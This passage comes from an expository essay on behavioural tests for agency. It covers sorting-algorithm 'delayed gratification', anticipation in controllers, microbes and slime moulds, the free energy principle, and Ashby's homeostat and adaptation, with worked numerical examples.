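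The rules themselves give reason to doubt this reading. Take the row 2 4 1 3 under the bubble rule, with no defects:

| Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so D is 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order falls with every swap, because the bubble and insertion rules only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and a swap doesn't change the order of any other pair. This is true even with defective cells. By this second measure, which is at least as natural as the first, the row never moves away from sorted order, so there is no delayed gratification. D does increase with more defects in the results, but that pattern depends on the choice of measure.

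It is also doubtful that cells under the bubble rule get round defects. If a defective cell can still be moved, its neighbours swap places with it, and with one such cell the row ended with no errors. If it cannot move at all, no number can pass it, because cells swap only with their neighbours. For example, if the 5 in 8 2 9 5 1 7 3 is immovable, the row ends as 2 8 9 5 1 3 7. Each side is in order, but the 1 never gets to the front. An error is a number smaller than the one before it, so this row has two, the 5 and the 1. This fits well with the reported averages of 1.91 errors with one immovable cell, 3.72 with two and 5.37 with three.

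The selection rule does give a cell a way around a defect, since a cell that cannot take one position can try the next. In Zhang and colleagues' example, which fits this rule, a cell of value 3 cannot enter the third position and goes to the fourth instead. But selection is the method that showed no clear trend as defects increased.

The study's other surprising result was that when a row mixed cells following different rules, cells with the same rule bunched together during sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. When bubble and selection cells shared a row, the proportion of cells whose neighbour followed the same rule peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two "rules" were identical. The researchers suggest this happens because selection takes about 1,100 swaps to sort a row and bubble about 2,450, so selection cells reach their places together and bubble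 cells catch up later.

Little criticism of this work has been published. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a pseudonymous forum user, vladiim, passes on the podcaster Brett Hall's objection that the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm once each number moves itself, and that it has been clear since at least 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair complaint about novelty, but it does not settle whether the patterns amount to agency, because a new kind of agent could also follow simple local rules.

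### When a whole does better than its parts

The table above shows that changing the measure can easily make a detour appear or vanish. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), Richard Watson, a computer scientist who studies evolution and learning, proposes making the choice less arbitrary by basing the measure on what a system's parts already tend to do. The parts often block one another, so that none can move without making things worse overall. If reorganising the same parts lets them do better by that original measure, the whole has more agency than its parts.

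Suppose two parts can each be in state + or −. Each part adds 1 point to the total when it is + and subtracts 1 when it is −. The pair adds 3 if the two states match and subtracts 3 if they don't. The total is therefore 5 for (+, +), 1 for (−, −) and −3 for a mixed pair. If only one part can change at a time, and only when this raises the total, a system at (−, −) stays there. Reaching (+, +) would take two changes, and the first would lower the total from 1 to −3.

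If experience strengthens the parts' tendency towards +, so that it counts for 4 points instead of 1, the totals become −5 for (−, −), −3 for a mixed pair and 11 for (+, +). A system at (−, −) then moves to a mixed pair and on to (+, +), and each step raises the new total. Its original total falls from 1 to −3 before rising to 5. This is delayed gratification in Watson's sense, and an observer can explain every step by the forces acting at the time. Watson accepts that such an explanation may always be available, but does not think it rules out agency.

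Watson points to simulations of networks to show how a system could acquire such a change without a designer. Occasional shocks scramble the parts of the network, which then settles again. Each time, the connections between parts that are active together become slightly stronger, a process known as Hebbian learning. Better arrangements tend to have larger basins of attraction, so the network settles in them more often, and learning enlarges those basins further. In time the network reaches good arrangements more reliably, including some it has never visited. It needs shocks while it learns, as the beads needed tilts, but afterwards it can leave a poor arrangement without one.

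Here the system itself supplies the detour, because the network's route depends on connections that its own history has changed, whereas the droplet's route depended on the acid around it. By the same standard, the sorting cells gain nothing, since their rules do not change during a run. The bead tree is harder to judge. A bead on its own can travel to the ring, but most beads in a tree never reach it, so the tree helps its beads only if their goal is to conduct charge rather than to reach the ring.

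That difficulty affects the whole proposal, because someone has to decide what the parts' ends are. Watson admits that we have no basis for saying a ball is supposed to roll downhill rather than get stuck. He replies that once we have fixed the parts' ends, we can measure objectively how well the whole serves them. The reply is sound, but comparing the two levels in this way doesn't establish whether either contains an agent.

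The scale of agency also starts very low. A ball rolling down a long slope can gain enough momentum to cross a small hump and reach a deeper valley. Watson accepts that this is slightly more than no agency, since the ball's speed carries some information about the slope behind it. He places it near the bottom of the scale because momentum records only one direction, and the ball loses that record when it turns.

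He also suggests that we might restrict agency to systems that can acquire their organisation for themselves, which would exclude Theseus. But a programmer could copy the connections of a trained network into a new one that had never learned anything. The copy would take the same detours as the original, so no experiment on those detours could show which network had found them for itself.

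## Second test: does it act before a disturbance takes effect?

A system that only corrects errors cannot act until an error has occurred. A thermostat does nothing until the room has cooled, so the people in it feel cold for a while however good the boiler is. The second test is whether a system acts before a disturbance takes effect, which can reduce or prevent the error.

The experimenter needs a sign that regularly comes before the disturbance, such as the sound of a toilet flushing before the shower turns scalding. In the most informative trial, the experimenter gives the sign but withholds the disturbance. A system that responds can't be correcting a deviation, because none has occurred. The experimenter should also try signals that have never preceded the disturbance, since a system that responds to every signal alike isn't using the sign as a warning.

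### What a warning is worth

Suppose that the temperature of a room changes from one step to the next according to

T(t+1) = T(t) + u(t) − d(t).

Here T(t) is the temperature at step t, u(t) is the number of degrees a controller adds (or removes, if u is negative), and d(t) is the number of degrees the weather removes. The target temperature is 20 degrees. A cold spell removes 3 degrees at each of three steps, and d is zero at every other step.

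A controller that regulates by error adds u = 20 − T degrees at each step. When the cold spell begins, the room is at 20, so the controller adds nothing and the temperature falls to 17. In each of the next two steps, the controller adds 3 degrees and the weather removes 3, so the room stays at 17. When the cold spell ends, the controller adds another 3 degrees and the room returns to 20. The room has been 3 degrees too cold for three steps, a total error of 9 degree-steps.

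A second controller also receives a warning on each step for which someone has forecast cold. It follows the rule

u = (20 − T) + 3w,

where w is 1 if there is a warning and 0 if there is none. If the cold comes, the extra heat exactly replaces what the weather takes, and the room stays at 20. If the warning is false, the room rises to 23 and stays there until the warnings stop. The costs after a warning are therefore:

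| | Cold comes | No cold comes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 9 | 0 |
| Heed the warning | 0 | 9 |

If a fraction p of warnings are true, the average loss is 9p from ignoring them and 9(1 − p) from heeding them. Heeding them leads to a smaller loss when p is more than half. For example, if 80 per cent of warnings are true, the average loss is 1.8 from heeding them and 7.2 from ignoring them.

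The threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a degree of cold does four times as much harm as a degree of heat, the harm from ignoring warnings is 36p, and heeding them does less harm when more than one in five is true. For this reason, an animal that bolts at every rustle may be behaving sensibly, even if most rustles are caused by the wind.

According to *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in organisms, acting in advance is most useful to organisms whose responses take a long time, provided the environment has reliable patterns. In an unchanging environment there is nothing to anticipate, and where changes are erratic, some organisms switch between responses at random.

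A mechanical system can pass this test. The second controller passes, and its rule contains only the present temperature, the present warning and two constants. Any heating system with an outdoor sensor can do the same. The rule does not include the fraction p. Whoever installed the controller judged that the warnings were good enough, and the controller would keep heating in response to them even if they all became false.

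### Rosen's definition

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set a stricter standard in *Anticipatory Systems* (1985). He defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment, or both, and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. The prediction is part of the system's present state, so this does not require the future to affect the present.

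The second controller meets this definition only if the wire from the warning to the heater counts as a model. A third controller might meet it by measuring air pressure and wind, calculating the temperature a few hours ahead and setting the heating by the result. But if its calculations agreed with the forecaster's warnings, the second and third controllers would heat the room at the same times, so a tester who only watches the room can't apply Rosen's definition. According to several theorems, good regulation requires a model. If those theorems applied here, the tester could infer that a controller has a model from how well it regulates the room.

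### Adjusting the body ahead of need

Living bodies constantly regulate in advance. Ivan Pavlov reported in 1902 that the stomach and pancreas release digestive enzymes before any food reaches them. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word *allostasis*, meaning "stability through change", for regulation that adjusts the body ahead of need. They contrasted it with homeostasis, which they understood as keeping values fixed by correcting errors.

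Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe allostasis as a higher level of control that changes the targets of a lower level. Body temperature and blood pressure rise and fall daily because the range the body maintains shifts with the time of day. When an animal notices a predator, its heart rate and blood pressure jump before anything has disturbed its body. Lower-level reflexes would normally bring these values down, but the higher level overrides them to prepare the animal for flight.

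One could object that this is only another reaction, caused by the sight of the predator instead of a change inside the body. Corcoran and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that the body changes in anticipation of future conditions before any of its essential variables has been disturbed. Every anticipatory response is a response to something present, but it still differs from one that comes after the disturbance. Whether a response counts as anticipatory depends on which variable the tester has in mind.

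The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* illustrates this problem. Its cells gather into a fruiting body, a mound in which some of them become tough spores. According to *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, a drop in nutrients is enough to trigger this, although biologists long thought the trigger was starvation, and the process stops if the supply improves. The drop is both a sign of starvation and the beginning of it. The bacteria are acting in advance if the essential variable is the cell's own store of energy, but they are responding to an error that has already occurred if it is the level of nutrients around them. A tester therefore has to name the variable before the trial, just as the first test required a list of states.

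Corcoran and colleagues also use three imaginary creatures to distinguish acting in advance from thinking ahead. One is a simplified bacterium that swims straight while food becomes more plentiful and turns in a random direction when food becomes scarcer. It responds only to the difference between what it senses now and what it sensed a moment ago.

Another version of the creature has an internal clock. The liquid around it grows colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy, and over time the creature comes to do its strenuous work in the warmer hours. It becomes less active in the evening before the temperature has fallen far. It also becomes active at its usual time on an unusually cold morning, when waiting would have saved energy. The most elaborate version can work out the results of different actions, including ones it never takes, and choose between them. Corcoran and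 colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for this ability.

The creature with the clock would pass the second test without any such ability, and so would real animals whose preparations look far-sighted. A horse grows its winter coat before the cold arrives, but Corcoran and colleagues note that it does so in response to changing day length, not by deciding to. They also suggest that all existing organisms may regulate in advance to some degree, since even *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, is more complex than their simplest creature. If so, the test does little to separate agents from non-agents among living things.

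### Pendulums, organisms and expected free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is an ambitious attempt to say what an organism has that a simpler system lacks. It starts from the observation that an organism can survive in only a small share of the states it could be in. Fish live in water, so being on land is a very improbable state for a fish. Friston measures this improbability as *surprise*, −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the sensory state s for that kind of organism. A state with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6.

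An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would take complete knowledge of what causes its sensations. It can, however, reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. In simplified notation, this free energy is

F = −ln p(s) + D[q(φ) ‖ p(φ | s)].

Here φ stands for the hidden causes of the sensation, q(φ) for the organism's estimate of them, and p(φ | s) for the best possible estimate given the sensation. D measures how far q(φ) is from p(φ | s) and is zero when they agree. The organism can lower F by improving its estimate, which the theory treats as perception, or by acting so that its sensations are less surprising. Together, these are called *active inference*. The estimate need not involve conscious thought, because any internal state that varies with the outside causes can serve as one.

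The account applies to anything with a *Markov blanket*, a set of states through which all influence between the inside and the outside passes. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) uses two pendulums on a movable beam to illustrate how simple such a system can be. The beam is the blanket because, once we know how it is moving, we learn nothing more about one pendulum from the motion of the other. When the pendulums swing in time, each one's state carries information about the other's, so we can describe each as inferring what the other is doing.

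Kirchhoff and colleagues call this *mere* active inference, and they deny that it makes the pendulums autonomous. A pendulum's next movement depends only on its present state and the push of the beam, and it cannot change how it is connected to its surroundings. Organisms perform *adaptive* active inference: they choose among actions according to their likely consequences. An animal that cannot swim, for example, has to stay away from the edge of a river without first falling in. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that to do this, it needs a model of future states and how they depend on its own actions.

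The animal chooses the course of action with the lowest *expected free energy*. Corcoran and colleagues explain this as the sum of two kinds of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity. In symbols, the expected free energy of a course of action a is

G(a) = D[q(o | a) ‖ p(o)] + E[H(o | φ)].

The first term, the risk, measures how far the outcomes o that the organism predicts if it does a differ from the outcomes it prefers, which the probabilities p(o) represent. The second term is the ambiguity. H(o | φ) is the uncertainty about what the organism will observe when the hidden state is φ, and E averages this over the states that a is likely to lead to. A walker who chooses a lit path over an equally short dark one is reducing ambiguity.

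The formula can be applied to the room with the warnings. Suppose that a controller gives 20 degrees a preferred probability of 0.9, and 17 and 23 degrees 0.05 each. Its warnings are right 80 per cent of the time, and its thermometer is exact, so the ambiguity is zero. If it heats, it predicts 20 degrees with probability 0.8 and 23 degrees with probability 0.2, and the risk is

0.8 ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.18.

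If the controller ignores the warning, it predicts 17 degrees with probability 0.8 and 20 degrees with probability 0.2, and the risk is about 1.92. It therefore heats. If warnings have reliability p, the expected free energy of ignoring one is (2p − 1) ln 18 higher than that of heeding it, so this controller heeds warnings when more than half of them are true.

This is the same threshold as before. As long as the warnings stay reliable, a controller that calculates expected free energy and one with a wire from the warning to the heater do the same thing. Kirchhoff and colleagues have described a real difference in how two kinds of system arrive at an action, but the second test only records the action.

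### What critics say about the free-energy account

Many people find it absurd to say that pendulums infer anything. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) point out that the mathematics should also hold for a candle flame, and that ordinary physics explains flames and pendulums more simply. Kirchhoff and Tom Froese had already raised the worry in 2017. In *The Problem of Meaning*, a later defence of the framework, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) concede that inference in the pendulums "is only a description". They think the framework's breadth is an advantage because one set of equations can represent both simple and complex systems, with adaptive active inference distinguishing the complex ones.

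That answer also requires a way to tell when adaptive active inference is more than a description. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without doing any such calculation. Kiverstein and colleagues cite a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and others, in which an artificial bacterium learned to swim towards food by minimising expected free energy. The simulation shows that the method can produce this behaviour, but not that real bacteria use it.

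Another criticism concerns the standard derivation's assumption that the system settles into a steady state, where its state keeps changing but the share of time it spends in each state does not. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that living things don't fit this description because development changes which states are possible, as when a caterpillar becomes a moth or an infant who could only crawl learns to walk. They add that an organism saves itself from danger by altering its own parameters or its connection to its surroundings, and that each change would break the steady state. They conclude that the free energy principle, as it now stands, is incompatible with their account of how organisms regulate themselves.

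Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an organism may be *metastable*, moving between temporary patterns that it revisits on average but never settles into. They expect that models of adaptive active inference can capture this, but know of none that have been built. They also report that Miguel Aguilera and others found that the mathematics applies only where the system and its environment influence each other symmetrically. This is a difficulty for a theory of agents, since an agent is supposed to control its side of the relationship.

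The steady-state criticism is less serious here than under the third test. A warning sign is useful only while it predicts the disturbance, so any test of anticipation already assumes a period in which the environment's patterns stay regular. If those patterns break down, a theory that assumes a steady state has much more to explain.

### Microbes that prepare for what comes next

Biologists have run versions of the second test on organisms without a nervous system. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria warm to about 37 °C in the mouth and only later reach the gut, where there is almost no oxygen. If they regulated purely by error, warmth should activate only the genes they need in warmth, and the genes they need without oxygen should stay inactive until the oxygen falls. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2008) compared the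 activity of the bacteria's genes after a change in temperature and after a change in oxygen. The two responses were strikingly similar, and warmth alone set off much of the response to low oxygen.

The link also works in the other direction. According to the summary in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, either heat or low oxygen activates both sets of genes. Low oxygen normally comes after the warmth, so activating heat-related genes in response to low oxygen can't prepare the bacteria for a temperature change that has already happened. The original study is good evidence that the bacteria's genes reflect which conditions occur together, but weaker evidence that they reflect which comes first.

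Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009), found that *E. coli* responds to one sugar by preparing for the next. In the gut, the bacteria meet lactose first and maltose farther along, about three hours later according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Lactose activates the genes for digesting both sugars, whereas maltose does not activate the lactose genes, so the link follows the order in which the bacteria meet the sugars. Bacteria already exposed to lactose can start on maltose without the usual pause in growth while a cell makes new enzymes.

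Yeast has a similar one-way link. As it ferments sugar, it goes through a series of stresses, starting with heat. According to the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*, wine yeast that senses heat begins to activate genes for dealing with the next stage. Exposure to the early stresses makes yeast more resistant to the later ones, but not the reverse.

These links might be accidents. The proteins that switch genes on are not perfectly selective, and *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* notes that they often bind to sites that belong to other genes. Lactose might activate the maltose genes through such crosstalk, with no benefit to the cell. One piece of evidence against this is that *E. coli* lost the response after many generations in a laboratory where lactose was always present and maltose never followed. That suggests the response puts the cell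 at a disadvantage when it serves no purpose, so an accidental response would be unlikely to last in the wild. The evidence is still narrow. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which tests for the same behaviour across seven carbon sources, identifies only two earlier studies that reported it in this species.

The slime mould *Physarum* is a different kind of case, because the experimenters chose the pattern themselves. Its feeding form, the plasmodium, is one large cell with many nuclei, and it crawls quickly in warm, damp conditions. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, exposed it to three pulses of cold, dry air at regular intervals, and it slowed down during each one. They then kept the conditions favourable, but the plasmodium slowed down again at about the time a fourth pulse would have come.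 According to *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009), the intervals in these experiments ranged from 30 to 90 minutes.

The missing fourth pulse provides the trial needed for the second test. The plasmodium slowed with no cold to react to, and its only cue was the rhythm of the earlier pulses. The slowing faded when no more pulses came, but a single new pulse some time later could bring the rhythm back.

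According to BioEd Online, Toshiyuki Nakagaki, one of the experimenters, and his group propose a simple mechanism in which the plasmodium contains many chemical oscillators that run at different speeds. Suppose pulses arrive at minutes 0, 60 and 120, and each gives every oscillator an equal push. An oscillator with a period of 60 minutes is at the same point in its cycle each time, so the pushes add up. For one with a period of 40 minutes, the second push comes one and a half cycles after the first and cancels it, leaving only the effect of the third. After the last pulse, the 60-minute oscillators are therefore swinging hardest, and they next peak at minute 180. The rhythm soon fades because oscillators with slightly different periods drift out of step.

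If this is how it works, the slime mould's anticipation resembles the motion of a child's swing, which after three well-timed pushes comes back when a fourth would be due. But a swing has one natural period, while a collection of oscillators can pick up any rhythm within a range.

### Does the individual anticipate, or its lineage?

Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the work on sugars and yeast, compares the microbes' behavior to that of Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell that came before food. In microbes, he says, "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar." The results are similar as long as events follow their usual order. But the microbe inherits its response instead of learning it, and this affects what has passed the test.

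The lineage's response depends on the likely future, but a single bacterium's does not. If maltose had not usually followed lactose, a single bacterium would still have turned on its maltose genes, because it inherited the link and has no record of how often maltose came. Its lineage would have been different, as the laboratory bacteria that lost the response demonstrate. The fraction p from the warning example shaped the lineage through the survival of cells with the right link.

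The bacterium is much like the controller with the wire, except that natural selection, rather than a heating engineer, matched its response to the future. The cell does act in advance, since it makes the enzymes itself and benefits from them when the maltose arrives. But its behaviour looks intelligent because the sign is matched to the event, and natural selection did that matching before the cell existed.

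The slime mould inherited the ability to pick up a rhythm, but not the particular rhythm it followed. Different plasmodia slowed at different intervals because the experimenters had exposed them to different intervals, so each had acquired its anticipation during its own life. Learned anticipation still depends on evolution, since Pavlov's dogs also inherited their ability to learn. To find out whether anticipation is learned or inherited, a tester can raise individuals of the same stock with different patterns of signs and disturbances and see whether their responses differ.

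### Physical systems that run ahead of what drives them

Even an individual whose lead depends on its own recent history need not be alive. In 2000 the physicist Henning Voss described pairs of systems in which one drives the other and the driven one runs ahead. He called the effect *anticipating synchronisation*. In one version, the driver x follows its own law, dx/dt = f(x), and the follower y obeys

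dy/dt = f(y(t)) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)].

The term in square brackets is the difference between the driver's current state and the follower's state a short time τ ago, and k sets how strongly the follower responds to it. The difference is zero only if the follower was in the driver's current state τ ago. When the arrangement is stable, the follower therefore settles into a motion that leads the driver's by τ. Voss found that this can happen even with chaotic drivers, whose motion is very hard to predict far ahead.

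For example, suppose the driver rises by one unit per second, so that x = t and f is always 1, and the delay is half a second. If y = t + 0.5, the follower's position half a second ago was t, which is where the driver is now. The bracket is therefore zero, so the follower keeps rising at one unit per second and stays half a second ahead of the driver.

In *On Strong Anticipation* (2010), Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey used such systems to argue that anticipation doesn't have to rest on predictions. They borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Daniel Dubois. *Weak* anticipation uses a model to predict what will happen, as Rosen's definition requires. *Strong* anticipation comes from the way a system is coupled to its surroundings, with no separate model running ahead of events. If they are right, seeing an organism act early isn't enough to show that it has represented the future. For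 example, people who tap along with a metronome usually tap slightly early, and delays in their nerves might be part of the reason.

A defender of Rosen can reply that Voss's follower does contain a model, since the driver's law f appears in its equation. This reply is strong for chaotic drivers, which the follower can lead only if its own law closely matches theirs, but it does not hold in every case. If we remove f from the follower in the simple example and leave only the delayed comparison, the follower settles at a lead of τ − 1/k seconds. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and k equal to 2.5, it still runs 0.1 seconds ahead, although nothing in it corresponds to the driver's speed. The lead is positive when kτ is above 1, and the system is stable when kτ is below about 1.57, so there is a small range in which the follower leads the driver without a copy of the driver's law.

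Another reply is that the follower only continues a motion already under way. Suppose that k is 1 and the driver in the original example stops abruptly at 10. The follower is at 10.5 by then, and under its own law it keeps rising until it comes to rest at 11. No adjustment of the delay would let it anticipate the stop. The bather who hears a flush, by contrast, responds to a sound that is nothing like hot water and is useful only because the two occur together. A stricter test could therefore require a disturbance that cannot be extrapolated from earlier events, signalled by something that does not resemble it.

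That requirement would exclude Voss's followers and probably the slime mould, whose only sign of the next cold pulse was earlier cold pulses. It would not exclude *E. coli*, which prepares for one sugar when it meets another. It also would not exclude the room controller with its wire, because a designer can connect any sign to any response.

Voss's follower also differs from the controller and the bacterium in that nothing depends on its lead. The controller's early heating keeps a room at 20 degrees, and the bacterium's early enzymes let it grow sooner. An engineer could make the follower's lead useful by connecting it to a heater. The circuit would then help keep a room warm, but the follower itself would move exactly as it did before.

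## Third test: does it find a new way of acting in a new environment?

The room controller and the bacterium that prepares for maltose passed the second test because an engineer or natural selection had already matched the sign to the event. The argument that adaptation is the mark of agency starts from cases like these. When a fixed policy succeeds, a match made beforehand may explain all of its success. But if the environment changes so that the policy fails, and the system changes its policy until it succeeds again, the old match can't explain the recovery, because it no longer holds. Unless the system already had the new policy stored, its behaviour must depend on how its earlier actions turned out. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by a similar dependence.

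*Feedback is central to agency* illustrates this with a driverless car. If the car only has to follow one known route on an empty road, its designer can program every turn in advance. The car needs feedback once there is other traffic in unknown positions. The essay calls any system that uses such feedback "adaptive", including a thermostat, but this report uses the word more narrowly. Suppose an installer mistakenly connects a heating thermostat to a cooler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and keeps it on. It senses the falling temperature throughout, but its rule never changes, so it fails the third test.

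To run the test, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a measure of success, such as an essential variable staying within its limits, and wait until the system has a policy that works.
2. Change the environment so that this policy fails, for example by reversing the effect of an action.
3. Record whether success returns, how long that takes and what the system does in the meantime.
4. If there are many individuals, check that they changed their behaviour and that the recovery isn't due to a few lucky ones outbreeding the rest.

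### Ashby's two loops

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) described how a machine with two loops could pass this test. The inner loop corrects errors according to its current settings. The outer loop acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. It then changes the inner loop's settings, without any information about which change would help, and keeps changing them until the variable is back within its limits. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

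One of his examples is an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. Suppose that the plane's roll, measured in degrees, changes from one step to the next according to

r(t+1) = r(t) − c × g × r(t).

Here g is the pilot's setting and c describes the connection to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the plane. With the normal connection, c is 1, and if g is 0.5, each step halves the roll, so a roll of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1.

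If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, c becomes −1, and each step multiplies the roll by 1.5. A roll of 4 degrees grows to 6, 9, 13.5 and then 20.3. An ordinary autopilot would continue this way until the plane crashed.

Now suppose the pilot has an outer loop that draws a new value of g at random whenever the roll exceeds 20 degrees. The loop first draws 0.2, and the roll increases to 24.3 degrees, so it draws again and gets −0.5. The roll then falls to 12.2, 6.1 and 3.0 degrees, and g stays at −0.5. Any value between −2 and 0 would have worked. The new setting compensates for the reversed ailerons, although nothing in the pilot represents the reversal.

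Ashby built a machine of this kind, the *homeostat*. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top and sent the other three units a current proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position. These currents pushed the other units' magnets, and the settings determined the direction and strength of each push. With some combinations of settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a knock, but with others they swung away faster and faster.

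Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions. Ashby took the value for each position from a published table of random numbers so that he was not choosing the answers himself. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch began moving to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

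In one trial, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another trial, he used two units and reversed the effect of the first on the second. The machine ended with a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, so the two reversals cancelled out.

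Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of when he built it. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because its new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

His example from nature was *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal that lives in ponds. The biologist Herbert Jennings let a cloud of carmine grains drift into its mouth. At first *Stentor* carried on as normal, then bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of the hairs that draw in water. If that failed too, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted at once, and after several more contractions it broke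 loose and swam away.

Ashby rightly inferred that something inside the animal must have changed, since the same grains now produced a different response, but its policy may have stayed the same. *Stentor* usually gave its responses in the same order, so it may have been working through a fixed list, just as James's Romeo may always have had a rule for walls. The homeostat's settings were also a fixed list, but nobody had arranged them to suit a particular disturbance.

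### How long blind search takes

A solution found by chance is useful only if it comes in time. Ashby supposed that each combination of settings has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and that one environment takes an average of one second to solve. If the same combination has to work in N environments, and its chances in them are independent, the probability of success is 1 in 10^N. The average time in seconds is then

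t = 0.1 × 10^N.

Three environments take 100 seconds, while twenty take 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3.2 billion centuries. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle found a milder form of the problem in a simulated robot, where adding units to the homeostat made it slower.

The homeostat also did not retain what it had found. If it adapted to one environment, then to another, and then returned to the first, it had to search from scratch, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. And it could not improve gradually, as a puppy does when it becomes steadier on its legs, because each combination of settings either held the magnets or didn't.

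Ashby's remedy was to make the parts of a system partly independent, so that one can change without upsetting the others. If a system working at the same speed could solve the twenty environments separately and keep each solution, it would need about 20 seconds in total. This works only if the problems can be solved separately. A learner driver who can barely keep the car in its lane finds that changing gear sends the car towards the pavement, and has to learn to do one without disturbing the other.

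A tester can learn something about how a system adapts by measuring how long it takes. If the system solves a problem with many interacting parts far faster than blind search could, it must be using something else, such as a partial solution it already had or feedback about which changes bring it closer to a solution.

### Noticing a drift towards the limit

Ashby took the limits of survival as given and asked how a system might stay within them. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo asked what a system needs before anything can be better or worse for it. Many theorists had looked for the answer in self-maintenance, the way a living cell continually rebuilds its own parts. Di Paolo argued that self-maintenance alone is all or nothing. A cell counts as alive until it stops maintaining itself, so a starving cell satisfies the definition as fully as a well-fed one.

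He concluded that a system also needs *adaptivity*. It must act differently depending on whether its state is moving towards the limit of survival or away from it, and when it is close to the limit and moving towards it, it must act to reverse direction. The direction and speed of the change matter as well as the present state. Suppose that one cell has 10 units of stored sugar and loses 2 an hour, while another has 4 units and loses 0.1 an hour. The first will run out in 5 hours and the second in 40. If the cells responded only to the size of their stores, the second would respond more urgently, even though the first will run out sooner.

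The homeostat has a crude version of this. Ashby required the limits that trigger a change of settings to lie inside the limits of survival, so that the system would act before it was too late. But the outer loop doesn't respond to changes within the inner limits, so a magnet drifting steadily outwards has no effect on the switch until it reaches 45 degrees.

Adaptivity is nevertheless different from adaptation. A bacterium could inherit a fixed rule that makes it swim faster whenever its store of sugar is falling. If the rule kept the store from running out, the bacterium would have adaptivity even though its policy had never changed. Conversely, a system could change its policy to restore some quantity that has nothing to do with its survival. Di Paolo's argument therefore explains why success might matter to a system, but we still need the third test to find out whether the system can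 succeed again by acting differently.

Both accounts depend on danger coming with some warning. Ashby pointed out that the homeostat would be helpless if one position of its magnets released a powerful spring, because the neighbouring positions would not trigger a change in time. Animals have the same weakness, which is why a tasteless poison kills them more easily than a bitter one. Ashby also described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and so lacked the signal that would normally have changed her behaviour when her body was in danger. As a small child she had broken an arm without complaint, and her mother had several times smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove.

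### Bacteria with two states to choose from

In *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes* (2006), Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues tested whether bacteria can find a suitable response without a dedicated signal for it. They gave *E. coli* two artificial sets of genes that suppressed each other. One set produced a green protein and an enzyme that makes glutamine, a nutrient the bacteria needed. The other produced a red protein and an enzyme that protects cells from the drug trimethoprim. A cell could therefore settle into a green state or a red one.

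The green state was useful in a liquid without glutamine, and the red state in a liquid with trimethoprim. The researchers had built nothing that would switch the genes according to the liquid. They started with cells in a neutral state, where both sets of genes were barely active, and slowed the cells' growth to make the green and red states stable. In a liquid that required neither enzyme, cells went green or red at random. Without glutamine they shifted towards green, and with trimethoprim towards red. The shift was almost complete after seven and a half hours.

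Such a result could come from selection alone. If half the cells turned green by chance and only those multiplied, the population would become green without any cell having responded to its situation. The researchers therefore counted cells before the population had grown much. Between half an hour and two hours after the move to the liquid without glutamine, the number of greener cells rose by 15 million per litre while less green cells fell by 12 million per litre, so most of the new green cells must have been existing cells that had changed. Later, the green cells also multiplied faster, and the researchers left open how much each process contributed to the final result.

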